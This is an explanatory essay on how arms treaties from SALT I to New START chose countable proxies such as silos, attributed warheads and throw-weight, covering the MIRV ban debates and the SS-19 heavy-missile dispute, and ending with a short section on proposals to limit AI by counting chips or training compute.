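# Counting rules and verifiable proxies in arms treaties and in proposed limits on AI

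## What a counting rule is and why treaties use one

A counting rule is a provision in an arms treaty that settles which items count toward a limit and how much each one counts. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) began writing such rules for their long-range nuclear forces in 1972, because each could see only part of what the other had. Satellites can count missile silos, which are concrete shafts in fixed places, but can't see how many warheads are on the missile inside. Negotiators therefore limited the silos and assigned each one a number of warheads based on the type of missile it held. For example, the two governments agreed in December 1987 to count ten warheads on each Soviet SS-18, a very large land-based missile, even if a particular missile carried fewer. The Soviet Union had 308 SS-18s in September 1990, which counted as 3,080 warheads. START I, the arms reduction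 treaty the two countries signed in July 1991, halved both numbers, to 154 missiles and 1,540 warheads. The US government's commentary on that treaty, the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, gives these figures.

The silo in this example is a proxy, something observable that a treaty limits in place of the thing the parties care about. Each government cared about how many warheads the other could land on its territory. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I Interim Agreement Fact Sheet* (2022) explains that in 1972 neither side let the other's inspectors in, and each checked the other by satellite. Treaties call such tools "national technical means", which include the satellites, radars and listening posts a country runs from outside the other's territory. *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study by the Office of Technology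 Assessment for the US Congress, includes a 1989 interview from the newspaper *Red Star* in which a Soviet general, Alexander Maksimov, said that images from orbit showed details 20 to 30 centimetres across, enough to pick out each player on a football pitch. But even images that sharp could not show what was under a closed silo lid.

A counting rule also has to specify when an item starts to count and how to treat unusual cases. Under START I (the *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*), a new silo counted once it had been dug and its concrete poured, or twelve months after digging began, whichever came earlier. A submarine's missile tubes counted from the day the submarine was first afloat. A silo whose missile was away for repair still counted as loaded, so neither side could lower its count by declaring launchers empty.

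### The parts of a strategic force

"Strategic" weapons are, roughly, those that can reach one superpower from the other. They are carried by land-based missiles, submarine-based missiles and heavy bombers. An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) has a range of more than 5,500 kilometres and is fired from a launcher on land, either a silo or a mobile vehicle. A submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM) is fired from a tube in the submarine's hull, which counts as its launcher. The Federation of American Scientists' *Glossary of Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Terms* gives the START I definition of a heavy bomber, which is one that has a range above 8,000 kilometres or carries long-range nuclear cruise missiles (small pilotless aircraft that fly to their targets). Negotiators often call all of these "delivery vehicles", counting a missile and its launcher together as one and a bomber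 as one.

A ballistic missile carries at least one reentry vehicle, the shell that brings a single warhead back down through the atmosphere. In ordinary speech, "warhead" means the bomb itself. In the START treaties, it means a unit of account, and "reentry vehicle" names the physical object. A missile carrying three reentry vehicles may therefore count as more than three warheads if the treaty assigns a higher number to its type. The assigned number is the missile's attributed warheads.

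Some missiles carry several reentry vehicles and scatter them around a single target. The more consequential design uses multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs). After the main rockets burn out, a small dispensing stage manoeuvres and releases each reentry vehicle on its own course, so one missile can strike several places. Some Soviet SS-11 missiles carried three reentry vehicles that crews could not aim separately, and START I counted each of those missiles as one warhead. SALT II, the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), lists the US Poseidon submarine missile as flight-tested with fourteen MIRVs. A single launcher could therefore represent one warhead or more than a dozen.

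Throw-weight, the useful weight a missile can deliver, limits how many reentry vehicles it can carry. SALT II defined throw-weight as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles, the mechanism that dispenses and aims them, and the penetration aids (decoys and similar devices for getting past defences). In modern designs, about half of it goes to the reentry vehicles. A hypothetical missile with 4,000 kilograms of throw-weight could therefore use 2,000 for reentry vehicles, enough for ten weighing 200 kilograms each.

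Comparing two forces by throw-weight can give a very different result from comparing them by warheads. In September 1990 Soviet missiles had a total throw-weight of 6,626 metric tons against 2,361 for American ones, nearly three times as much. Yet the Soviet missile force had only about 15 percent more attributed warheads, 9,416 against 8,210. START I limited both measures. Its ceiling of 3,600 tons of throw-weight required the Soviet Union to cut by 46 percent and the United States not at all, whereas its ceilings on missile warheads required cuts of 48 percent and 40 percent respectively. The choice of unit largely determines how much each side must give up, which is one reason negotiators fought over units as hard as over totals.

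### Four tests of a proxy

A good proxy is something the other side can see or inspect. It tracks what the parties worry about, neither side can easily replace it with something uncounted, and negotiators can define it in words that both sides read the same way.

Silos are easy to see, partly because they are large and partly because the parties agreed to keep them visible. In the *Interim Agreement* (1972), the part of SALT I that dealt with offensive missiles, each side agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites or deliberately hide its launchers. Missiles on trucks are harder to see. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a 2011 report for the US Congress, says that before START I the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had produced and feared that some were hidden. The treaty therefore placed monitors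 outside the plants that assembled these missiles and required notice when the missiles moved.

The gap between a proxy and the danger it stands for can sometimes be calculated. Under START I's counting rules, the United States had 10,563 warheads in September 1990. An unclassified tally that the Office of Technology Assessment reprinted that year put the American force at 13,292 as of January. The two counts nearly agree on missile warheads (8,210 under the treaty and 8,146 in the tally). The whole gap comes from bombers, to which the treaty attributed fewer weapons than they could carry. A single total can therefore be accurate for one part of a force and far off for another, and both governments knew this about START I's total when they signed.

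Replacement is the hardest test to judge in advance, because the limit itself changes what people do. Before a treaty, the number of silos may be a fair guide to the number of warheads. Once silos are limited, each side has a reason to put more warheads in each one, as happened under SALT I, when warheads multiplied despite a freeze on launchers. Each side can also shift its effort to weapons the limit doesn't cover. The Office of Technology Assessment listed several legal ways around the START limits then under negotiation, including building missiles and keeping them in storage, and putting nuclear cruise missiles on ships and submarines.

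A weapons limit is hard to check if the treaty doesn't define what it counts. SALT I defined intercontinental missiles as those with a range greater than the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the continental United States and the northwestern edge of the continental Soviet Union. SALT II kept that definition and added the figure, 5,500 kilometres, which left less to argue about. The Moscow Treaty of 2002 capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 2,200 without an agreed definition of which warheads counted. Each government declared its own number, and the Congressional Research Service notes that neither could confirm the other's. The Bush administration was content with this because it expected both countries to reduce anyway. Between governments that trusted each other less, a limit on an undefined item would settle very little.

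### Ease of checking against closeness to the danger

The first two tests tend to conflict. Silos are easy to check but are only a rough measure of what people fear. The number of reentry vehicles on a given missile is a much closer measure, but checking it requires an on-site inspection. Under New START, the US-Russian treaty of 2010, each side could make up to ten visits a year to the other's missile, submarine and bomber bases. At missile and submarine bases, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its reentry vehicles, which the host could cover as long as the number remained clear. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* describes the procedure. New START did not count warheads in storage, though they are also part of the danger because crews could load them later.

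Closer inspection is expensive and can expose secrets. In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment put the direct cost of inspections under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles at about $40 million a year. Preparing American sites so that Soviet inspectors would learn only what they were entitled to was a larger expense. It might cost a few hundred million dollars for some tens of sites, and could cost tens of billions for many hundreds. Inspections at private firms also had to respect the US Constitution's protections for property and against searches. The agency concluded that no objective formula could show how much verification is enough.

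Counting rules can become more accurate as countries gain experience with inspections. By 2010 the United States and Russia had fifteen years of inspections behind them, and some of the New START negotiators had been START I inspectors. That experience made it easier to count the warheads actually on each missile, where START I had attributed a set number to each missile type. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* describes the change. The rule for bombers, however, became less accurate. START I attributed ten warheads to most American bombers equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, while New START counted every deployed bomber as one.

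The four main agreements, with dates and ceilings mostly as the Arms Control Association lists them, show the unit moving from the launcher toward the warhead:

| Agreement | Signed | Unit counted | Main ceiling | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I (Interim Agreement) | May 1972 | Launchers: silos and submarine tubes | US: 1,054 silos and 710 tubes; USSR: 1,618 silos and 950 tubes | Expired October 1977 |
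| SALT II | June 1979 | Launchers and heavy bombers | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | Never entered into force |
| START I | July 1991 | Deployed delivery vehicles; attributed warheads | 1,600 delivery vehicles; 6,000 warheads | In force December 1994; expired December 2009 |
| New START | April 2010 | Deployed delivery vehicles; reentry vehicles aboard missiles, plus one warhead per bomber | 700 delivery vehicles; 1,550 warheads | In force February 2011; expired February 2026 |

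SALT II had some effect even without ratification. President Carter asked the US Senate to set it aside after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, but both governments pledged to keep to its terms. President Reagan dropped the American pledge in May 1986. Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023 and later offered to keep observing the treaty's central limits informally after it expired. The United States did not respond, and Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, reported that the two countries now have no legally binding limits on deploying strategic weapons.

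### Chips in place of silos

Some people want to limit artificial intelligence by the same method. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips, and usually measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one arithmetic step. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 steps a second would perform nearly 10^26 FLOP in a hundred days. In the first stage of training, pretraining, the model learns to predict text. Later stages, together called post-training, shape its skills and behaviour, often through reinforcement learning (repeated attempts at tasks, with rewards for success). The worry is about what the finished model can do, which an outsider cannot tell by looking at the computers. But inspectors could count the chips and estimate the FLOP from their number and running time, so some proposals would limit chips or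 FLOP for the same reason that negotiators once limited silos. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, judged that the foreseeable difficulties of verifying such an agreement could be reduced to levels that nuclear arms control has already managed, but only if governments prepare. They would need affordable ways to check hardware without exposing its owners' secrets, and an initial verification system, even an incomplete one, that they could finish quickly once the political will appeared.

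## Choosing what to count: missile launchers in SALT I

On 26 May 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the two agreements that make up SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country to defend two sites with systems that shoot down incoming warheads. The Interim Agreement covered offensive missiles for five years while the two governments negotiated a more complete agreement. It limited launchers because satellites could count them, whereas counting warheads would have required inspectors, whom the Soviet Union refused to admit. The leaders had little interest in limiting warheads in any case. Michael Krepon, co-founder of the Stimson Center research institute, argues in Arms Control Wonk's *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age* (2016) that hard-liners in both capitals thought MIRVs (multiple warheads on one missile, each able to hit a separate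 target) were necessary and took care to avoid negotiating a ban.

### What the two governments froze

The *Interim Agreement* sets no number for land-based missiles. Each side promised not to start building additional fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, though it could finish those already under active construction. This held the United States to 1,054 silos and, according to the Arms Control Association, the Soviet Union to about 1,618. The Soviet total depended on which unfinished silos one counted. Kieninger's *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels* (2016), a history based on declassified American records, puts it at 1,607. Norris and Cochran's *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946–1989*, a set of tables from the Natural Resources Defense Council, lists only 1,547 Soviet ICBM launchers at the end of 1972.

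The two governments did write numbers for submarines into a protocol. The United States had 656 missile tubes on 41 submarines and could go up to 710 on 44. The Soviet Union had 740 tubes in service or under construction and could go up to 950, on no more than 62 modern submarines. Each tube above the starting level had to replace a launcher on an older submarine or an ICBM launcher of a type deployed before 1964. The country had to start dismantling the old launcher when the new submarine began sea trials. Modern missiles counted toward the ceiling on any submarine, so neither side could get around it by putting new missiles into old submarines.

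To use its allowance, the United States would have had to retire its 54 older ICBM launchers, which held Titan missiles (Aerospace Corporation, 2021). This was a poor trade because American missile submarines then had sixteen tubes each. The administration's briefing paper, *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), estimated that it would yield about three boats and 48 missiles. The United States never made the trade and still had 656 submarine tubes in 1979. The Soviet Union had more old launchers to give up. Its SS-7 and SS-8 launchers had peaked at 220 in 1965, according to the later edition of the tables by Norris and Cochran (1997), and its total ICBM launchers fell from 1,587 in 1975 to 1,398 in 1978 while it added submarine tubes.

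### What the freeze left out

The ceilings did not cover bombers. At the end of 1972 the United States had 457 bombers with an estimated 3,845 weapons, nearly half of its strategic arsenal. The Soviet Union had 157 bombers with 568 weapons.

The ceilings also applied only to "fixed" ICBM launchers, which left out missiles on trucks or trains. The American delegation had wanted to ban these because they would be hard to verify. It withdrew the proposal six days before the signing and instead declared unilaterally that the United States would consider deploying such missiles inconsistent with the agreement's objectives. The United States also made a unilateral statement on what counted as a "heavy" missile, because the two delegations could not agree on a definition.

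The two sides also disagreed about whose submarines counted. The Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said that the United States and its NATO allies could together have up to 50 modern missile submarines with 800 tubes, which left the allies nine submarines and 144 tubes. If the allies built more than they already had or were building, he said, the Soviet Union could build more too. The Americans rejected the argument, and he repeated it on the day of the signing.

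The omission of warheads mattered most. Article IV let each side modernise and replace its existing missiles, so a side could replace a missile carrying one warhead with a missile carrying three without changing its launcher count.

American officials relied on this when they defended the unequal ceilings. Marshall Wright, who handled relations with Congress for the White House, had warned in May 1972 that the public would ask why the United States had settled for fewer launchers. Officials answered that it had more warheads. In June Alexander Haig, deputy to Nixon's national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, wrote to Ronald Reagan that the 1,710 American missiles amounted to about 5,900 warheads, against 3,700 for the Soviet Union. Haig seems to have counted refits that had not yet happened, since by Norris and Cochran's figures American missiles did not carry that many until 1975. Kissinger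 told senators the same month that the American lead in warheads would last through the five years even if the Soviet Union deployed MIRVs.

### How warheads multiplied under a fixed ceiling

A side's total number of missile warheads is its number of launchers multiplied by the average number of warheads per launcher. The Interim Agreement capped only the number of launchers.

In 1969 the United States had 54 silos with Titan II missiles, 1,000 silos with Minuteman missiles and 656 submarine tubes with Polaris missiles. Each missile counted as one warhead, except for ten Minutemen that carried a radio transmitter for broadcasting launch orders in a nuclear war. Some Polaris missiles carried three warheads, but crews could not aim them separately, so the tables count each of those missiles as one warhead.

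Between August 1970 and July 1975 the Air Force put a new missile, the Minuteman III, which carried three reentry vehicles, into 550 of the silos. In March 1971 the Navy began sending submarines to sea with Poseidon missiles, which carried up to ten each. It eventually converted 31 of its 41 submarines, with 16 tubes each, for a total of 496 converted tubes.

| Launchers | Number | Warheads before refitting | Warheads after refitting |
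|---|---|---|---|
| Titan II silos | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Minuteman silos not given Minuteman III | 450 | 440 | 440 |
| Silos refitted with Minuteman III | 550 | 550 | 1,650 |
| Polaris tubes not refitted | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| Tubes refitted with Poseidon | 496 | 496 | 4,960 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,700 | 7,264 |

The final total exactly matches Norris and Cochran's count for the end of 1978. The number of warheads had risen more than fourfold with no change in the number of launchers. Most of the growth came from the submarines. Refitting one submarine raised its load from 16 warheads to 160. Adding that many warheads with new Polaris submarines would have taken nine of them, and the ceiling left room for only three. The 1997 edition suggests that Poseidon missiles probably averaged nine warheads rather than ten for most of the decade, which would lower the total to 6,768, still about four times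 the starting figure.

The Soviet Union followed a few years later, flight-testing MIRVs from the summer of 1973 and deploying them from the next year. The table below combines Norris and Cochran's figures with the Soviet total for 1979 from an earlier edition, by Norris, Arkin and Cochran, *US–USSR Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces, 1946–1987*.

| | End of 1972 | End of 1979 |
|---|---|---|
| US missile launchers | 1,710 | 1,710 |
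| US missile warheads | 4,028 | 7,232 |
| US strategic warheads, including bombers | 7,873 | 10,800 |
| Soviet missile launchers | 2,050 | 2,391 |
| Soviet missile warheads | 2,005 | 6,003 |
| Soviet strategic warheads, including bombers | 2,573 | 6,571 |

Soviet missile warheads tripled between 1972 and 1979, while launchers increased by about a sixth. On land, the number of ICBM launchers fell, while ICBM warheads grew to well over twice their 1972 number.

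These totals are estimates. The Pentagon published lower ones, 5,700 American warheads against 2,500 Soviet in mid-1972 and 9,200 against 6,000 in January 1980. Much of the difference in the American totals comes from bombers, whose full loads the Pentagon did not want to reveal. US intelligence did not know how many warheads Soviet missiles actually carried, so Norris and Cochran assumed either the most a missile could carry or the number that later treaty rules assigned to it. Both sets of figures show large growth on each side and a smaller American lead in proportion. The ratio of American to Soviet warheads fell from about 3 to 1.6 in Norris and Cochran's figures and from 2.3 to 1.5 in the Pentagon's, although the American lead in the Pentagon's figures stayed at 3,200 warheads.

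The growth worried strategists because it changed how many missiles a first strike required. When every missile carries one warhead, an attacker must use at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys. In 1969 the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency calculated that 400 Soviet SS-9s, a large ICBM, could send 3,200 warheads against the 1,000 Minuteman silos if each carried eight. A missile with many warheads is also an attractive target, so in a crisis each side would have a reason to fire before it lost its own.

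### Attempts to ban MIRVs

The American MIRV programme was seven years old when the two leaders signed. President Johnson authorised it in January 1965, partly to overwhelm the missile defence that the Soviet Union was expected to build and partly because adding warheads was cheaper than adding missiles. The first flight test came on 16 August 1968. By June 1969 the United States had tested MIRVs on Minuteman missiles seven times and had scheduled 21 more tests over the following year.

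US intelligence had concluded in 1968 that it could detect MIRV flight tests but could not tell whether a deployed missile carried MIRVs. The United States could therefore have checked a ban on testing by satellite or radar, but the ban would have worked only if it took effect before either side had tested enough to trust the weapon. A ban on deployment alone would have required inspectors to look at the missiles.

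Gerard Smith, who directed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency and led the American delegation, proposed in May 1969 that both sides "stop where we are". His plan would have frozen ICBM launchers and banned MIRVs, mobile ICBMs and missile defences. The State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting* record that Nixon called the idea "a gimmick" that June. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, opposed even a one-year pause in testing. When Nixon asked why MIRVs mattered, Wheeler said they could hit more targets. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary, thought one could argue that a ban would affect the two sides about equally. Smith asked whether both countries would be better off in ten years with MIRVs.

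At the same meeting, Wheeler raised a serious objection to relying on tests, suggesting that the Soviet Union could hide MIRV tests by carrying them out on a shorter-range missile. David Packard, Laird's deputy, contrasted an open society with a closed one: "We couldn't deploy and have it unknown. They can." A ban checked only from outside would constrain the United States more than the Soviet Union if the Soviet Union was willing to cheat.

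Officials at the State Department still wanted to try for a MIRV ban. In *Preferred Limitations in SALT*, a memo written a month before the talks moved to Vienna, Spiers (1970) argued that a ban with very low levels of missile defence would serve American security best. The State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 49* lists the four negotiating options that Nixon ordered that March, one of which included a ban.

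In April 1970 the American delegation offered a ban, with on-site inspection, on testing and deploying MIRVs but not on producing them. The Soviet delegation responded by proposing a ban, without inspection, on producing and deploying them but not on testing them.

Each proposal preserved what the side making it most needed. In an interview with WGBH, the Boston public broadcaster, a member of the American delegation explained the Soviet objection to the American proposal. The United States had already tested a MIRV and could have gone on manufacturing them by the thousand, ready to be mounted on missiles, while the Soviet Union could not have tested even one. The Soviet proposal would have let Soviet engineers catch up through testing, and would then have relied on a production ban that satellites could not check because production took place inside factories.

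Kieninger concludes that Nixon and Kissinger added inspection to the American offer so that Moscow would refuse it. A refusal would satisfy a Congress that wanted a ban, without endangering the programme. Krepon writes in an earlier article, *MIRVs and Remorse, Sort Of* (Arms Control Wonk, 2009), that the American conditions also included inspecting Soviet anti-aircraft missiles, limiting upgrades to them and dismantling early-warning radars. He also quotes Kissinger, who wrote in his memoirs that the offer would give the administration "the positive public posture of having favored comprehensive limitations".

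The United States could have made a better offer. A presidential advisory committee under John McCloy advised that US intelligence could monitor a ban without inspectors. According to a document in the National Security Archive, the committee suggested accepting the Soviet proposal to ban production and deployment and adding a ban on flight tests. It noted that Washington had never proposed a test ban without also requiring on-site inspection. The US delegation asked for permission to add a production ban to the American proposal, but the White House refused.

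It is hard to know whether Moscow would have accepted a test ban. The delegate WGBH interviewed recalled that some senior Soviet officials believed their government would have agreed to one, even though it would have left only the United States with a tested weapon. Kissinger believed it would have refused. Kieninger thinks a test ban stopped being acceptable to Moscow once the Americans finished their tests in the summer of 1970. If so, the best chance came in 1969, when Nixon kept his delegates from raising the subject and the Soviet delegates did not raise it either.

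### Whether the ceiling encouraged MIRVs

Critics of SALT I argue that limiting launchers pushed both sides to add warheads. Smith had warned Nixon's advisers of this in 1969, saying that if they left some weapons unrestricted, "you divert the arms race into the permitted channels". McCloy told Nixon in May 1971 that simple ceilings on ICBMs and SLBMs would start a new competition in MIRVs. Looking back at the later numbers, Kieninger argues that the agreement spurred the arms race and led the Nixon administration to spend more on strategic weapons.

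Defenders reply that the decision to build MIRVs came first and that the freeze at least stopped the Soviet Union from adding silos. For the United States, the dates support them. American ICBM launchers had stood at 1,054 and submarine tubes at 656 since 1967. In his 1983 Time essay *A New Approach to Arms Control*, Kissinger pointed out that the agreed totals matched what the Pentagon had chosen long before anyone thought of arms control. A ceiling that matches a country's existing plans cannot explain much of its later behaviour. Judging from Norris and Cochran's warhead counts, by the end of 1972 the Air Force had already converted 300 of the 550 silos it would eventually convert for MIRVs, and the Navy about 12 of its 31 submarines.

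Missile defence also does not explain why the United States kept fitting MIRVs after the ABM Treaty barred the Soviet Union from defending more than two sites. Krepon's 2016 article attributes this to two other motives, the wish to strike more targets and the need to offset a Soviet force that was growing by 200 to 300 missiles a year. Laird wrote in 1985 that MIRVs were the only feasible response because Congress was hostile to defence spending.

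The ceiling could have had more effect on the Soviet Union, which was still building. In its briefing notes, the Nixon administration estimated that the Soviet Union, by building eight or nine submarines a year, could have 80 to 85 modern boats and more than 1,000 submarine missiles within five years. The agreement allowed 62 boats and 950 tubes. The evidence for an effect on silos is weaker. By Norris and Cochran's figures, the Soviet Union added 308 ICBM launchers in 1970, 150 in 1971 and 36 in 1972, so construction was slowing before the freeze, and the administration conceded in the same notes that the Soviets might not have intended to build more. The CIA saw the first signs of a Soviet MIRV programme in June 1969, three years before the signing, so the programme was not a response to the ceiling.

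The evidence therefore fits a modest version of the criticism. The launcher ceiling did not start either country's MIRV programme, but it gave neither a reason to stop, and it made adding warheads the main legal way for a missile force to grow. The ceiling also had some value that critics tend to overlook, because once each missile could carry several warheads, every silo or tube that a side did not build meant several fewer warheads.

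The critics' larger complaint is about the failure to ban MIRVs, and several of the officials involved came to agree. In April 1973 Kissinger warned Nixon that unlimited Soviet MIRVs could eventually put the United States at a disadvantage. Kissinger's *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs* that spring included among its options a freeze that would let the United States keep its MIRVs but allow the Soviet Union none on its ICBMs. Brezhnev rejected such a freeze in May. By August Kissinger was telling James Schlesinger, then defence secretary, that the American position was "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward".

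Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world more thoughtfully" in 1969 and 1970. In 1979 he told the Senate that both countries would have been better off if they could have avoided developing MIRVs. Krepon doubts that Kissinger had failed to think it through, because Kissinger sent Nixon a memo in July 1970 on how vulnerable American silos would become once the Soviet Union had MIRVs too. William Hyland, who served on Kissinger's staff, wrote in 1987 that the refusal to ban MIRVs was the key decision in the history of SALT I and had damaged American security. But he doubted that Nixon and Kissinger could have made the Pentagon accept both a MIRV ban and a sharp limit on missile defences and then persuaded the Soviets to agree.

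By the time Kissinger first expressed regret publicly, the two governments had settled for limiting MIRVs after failing to ban them. At Vladivostok in November 1974, Brezhnev and President Ford agreed that each side could put MIRVs on no more than 1,320 launchers. To check that number, each side would have to work out from outside which of the other's launchers held MIRVs.

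## Defining the counted item: heavy missiles and the Soviet SS-19

SALT I let both sides put new missiles into their existing silos, with one main exception. Article II of the *Interim Agreement* barred them from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for older types deployed before 1964, into launchers for newer types of "heavy ICBMs". The Americans worried about the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile of the time. According to an official account reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation, the ban kept the Soviet Union from replacing its older missiles with ones like the SS-9. But the agreement never defined "light" or "heavy", and within three years the Soviet Union was replacing the SS-11, a light missile, with the much larger SS-19.

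### What the two sides agreed in 1972

The American negotiators first tried to define a heavy missile by volume, as any missile above 70 cubic metres, roughly the volume of an SS-11. The Soviets refused. Sidney Graybeal, who worked on the talks and later handled compliance questions with the Soviets, described the attempt in a closed hearing, published as the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). He believed the Soviets refused because they knew how big the SS-19 was going to be.

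The Americans then tried to limit the size of the silos, which seemed to reduce the need to define the missile. At the Moscow summit on 23 May 1972, Brezhnev said irritably, "You cannot put large missiles into small holes." Kissinger answered that it was more complicated than that, according to the transcript the Federation of American Scientists quotes. A silo is usually wider than its missile, so engineers can fit a larger missile by using the space differently.

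The negotiators were also short of time. In a cable on 19 May, Kissinger (1972) told Gerard Smith, the chief American delegate, that Nixon wanted a final agreement by 24 May. The definition of a heavy missile was on the Soviet list of unsettled points.

The wording of the silo rule changed several times in the last days. According to the American notes of the 25 May talks, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversations*, Kissinger accepted a Soviet text that ruled out any increase in silo size. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, then offered what he called a concession, under which silos would not be "substantially" increased. Kissinger protested that Brezhnev had called the similar word "significantly" meaningless and had wanted to return to a figure of 10 to 15 percent. When the talks resumed, Kissinger proposed keeping "significantly" and adding a statement that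 it meant 10 to 15 percent. Leonid Smirnov, a deputy head of the Soviet government, thought this too specific and asked, "And if we have, say 15½%, what do we do about that?"

On 26 May the heads of delegation initialled an agreed statement that modernisation would not "significantly" increase the dimensions of ICBM silos. Smith said this meant an increase of no more than "10-15 percent of the present dimensions", and Vladimir Semenov, the chief Soviet delegate, confirmed that the Soviet side understood it the same way.

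This limit was loose. It stated the maximum as a range, which left unclear whether an increase of 12 percent was allowed. It also limited a silo's dimensions rather than its volume, which grows faster. Volume depends on depth and the square of the diameter, so making a silo 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper increases its volume by 52 percent (1.15 × 1.15 × 1.15 ≈ 1.52). The rule kept the SS-9 out of SS-11 silos, as the Americans intended, but left room for a missile between the two in size. Graybeal told the senators that nobody should have dreamed the rule solved the problem of the SS-19. A Soviet adviser had already let an American counterpart know, unofficially, that larger missiles were coming.

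The American delegation could not get an agreed definition of a heavy ICBM, so it announced its own on the day of the signing. The United States would consider an ICBM heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service on either side. The delegation gave no percentage, and it expressed regret that the Soviet delegation had refused to agree on a definition. The Soviet delegation had argued throughout the talks that the agreement did not need one, and it made clear that it did not accept the American version.

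### The SS-19 and the charge of violation

The Soviet Union first flight-tested the SS-19 in April 1973. It was larger than the SS-11 by a margin that the American government considered significant. It could also carry more than three and a half times as much, with a throw-weight of 4,350 kilograms compared with 1,200 for the SS-11, according to data the two governments later exchanged for START I. An SS-11 counted as one warhead, whereas the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* lists the SS-19, under its Soviet name RS-18, as flight-tested with six independently targetable reentry vehicles. Replacing SS-11s with SS-19s in 100 silos could therefore increase the number of warheads from 100 to 600.

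The United States did not raise the matter until early 1975. Raymond McCrory, who ran the CIA's support staff for SALT, told the senators that analysts could not measure the new missile's volume precisely until some time after the first tests. Officials then argued about how to approach Moscow. They took the question to the Standing Consultative Commission, created under the ABM Treaty, where officials from the two countries discussed compliance in private.

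Graybeal, then the US commissioner, said the United States complained only that the SS-19 was inconsistent with the United States' own unilateral statement. The Soviet Union had rejected that statement in 1972, so it could reply that it had broken no promise. The State Department's 1979 compliance report, printed with the hearing, concluded that the size of the SS-19 did not violate the Interim Agreement. The report says the United States raised the issue to emphasise how much the distinction between light and heavy missiles mattered. The commission soon dropped the subject because the SALT II negotiators were already working on a definition. Graybeal did not want two sets of negotiators on one issue, since "you are likely to buy the same horse twice".

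The legal answer did not satisfy critics in the United States. A list of alleged Soviet violations and circumventions in the CIA's archive puts the replacement of the "light" SS-11 by the "heavy" SS-19 first under the Interim Agreement. Members of Congress also complained, and Graybeal recalled being asked whether the SS-19, even if it was not a technical violation, violated the agreement "as presented to Congress". Some of the administration's explanations in 1972 had suggested that the unilateral statement and other measures would control the problem of light and heavy missiles. Graybeal replied that explanations to Congress cannot change what the other side has signed. He was right about the law, but senators who had relied on those explanations had reason to feel misled. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* argued that such legalistic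 defences could be self-defeating if officials ignored the political setting.

The SS-19 also became part of a larger argument about throw-weight. The OSD Historical Office's *SALT II*, a chapter in the Pentagon's official history, describes how James Schlesinger, defence secretary from 1973 to 1975, feared that the SS-19 and the even larger SS-18 would combine heavy payloads with MIRVs and better accuracy, so that a couple of hundred of them might destroy most American land-based missiles in a surprise attack. Schlesinger wanted SALT II to bring the two sides' throw-weights roughly level, which he called "essential equivalence". Kissinger preferred to bargain over launchers, MIRVed missiles and reentry vehicles, partly because those limits were easier to negotiate.

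In 1972 the Joint Chiefs of Staff considered a Soviet first strike on the Minuteman silos extremely unlikely, and the Air Force thought others were exaggerating the threat. Analysts at the National Security Council argued that even if the silos became vulnerable, American submarines could still retaliate. These judgments came before the SS-19 flew, but the argument about submarines applied whichever missile the Soviet Union put in its silos.

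### The repair in SALT II

A note accompanying the November 1975 draft of SALT II, held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, still listed the definition of a heavy ICBM as unresolved. The treaty signed in June 1979 defined it as an ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest light ICBM that either side had deployed on the day of signature. Both sides understood that missile to be the SS-19. Because exceeding either weight was enough, a side could not escape the definition by building a missile with a lighter body and a heavier payload.

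The treaty defined launch-weight as the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Throw-weight included the devices that aim or release the reentry vehicles, but a common understanding excluded any device that could add more than 1,000 metres per second to the reentry vehicles' speed. Without that cut-off, the two sides could have disagreed about whether a powerful final stage was part of the payload or the rocket.

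SALT II kept the ban on converting light launchers into heavy ones, but changed the silo rule to allow an increase of no more than 32 percent in a silo's original internal volume, through the diameter, the depth or both. The new figure probably came from the old one, because widening a silo by 15 percent without deepening it increases its volume by 32 percent. The new rule did not allow a side to increase both the diameter and the depth by 15 percent, which would have added 52 percent. It measured increases from the silo's dimensions on 26 May 1972, or on the day it became operational if that was later, so successive enlargements could not add up to more than 32 percent.

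The United States accepted that the SS-19, which it had called heavy, was legally light, in exchange for a clear definition that would also apply to the next Soviet missile. The treaty also barred any ICBM heavier than the heaviest one already deployed. A separate rule, with a five percent tolerance, determined when a missile counted as a new type, which matters for later disputes.

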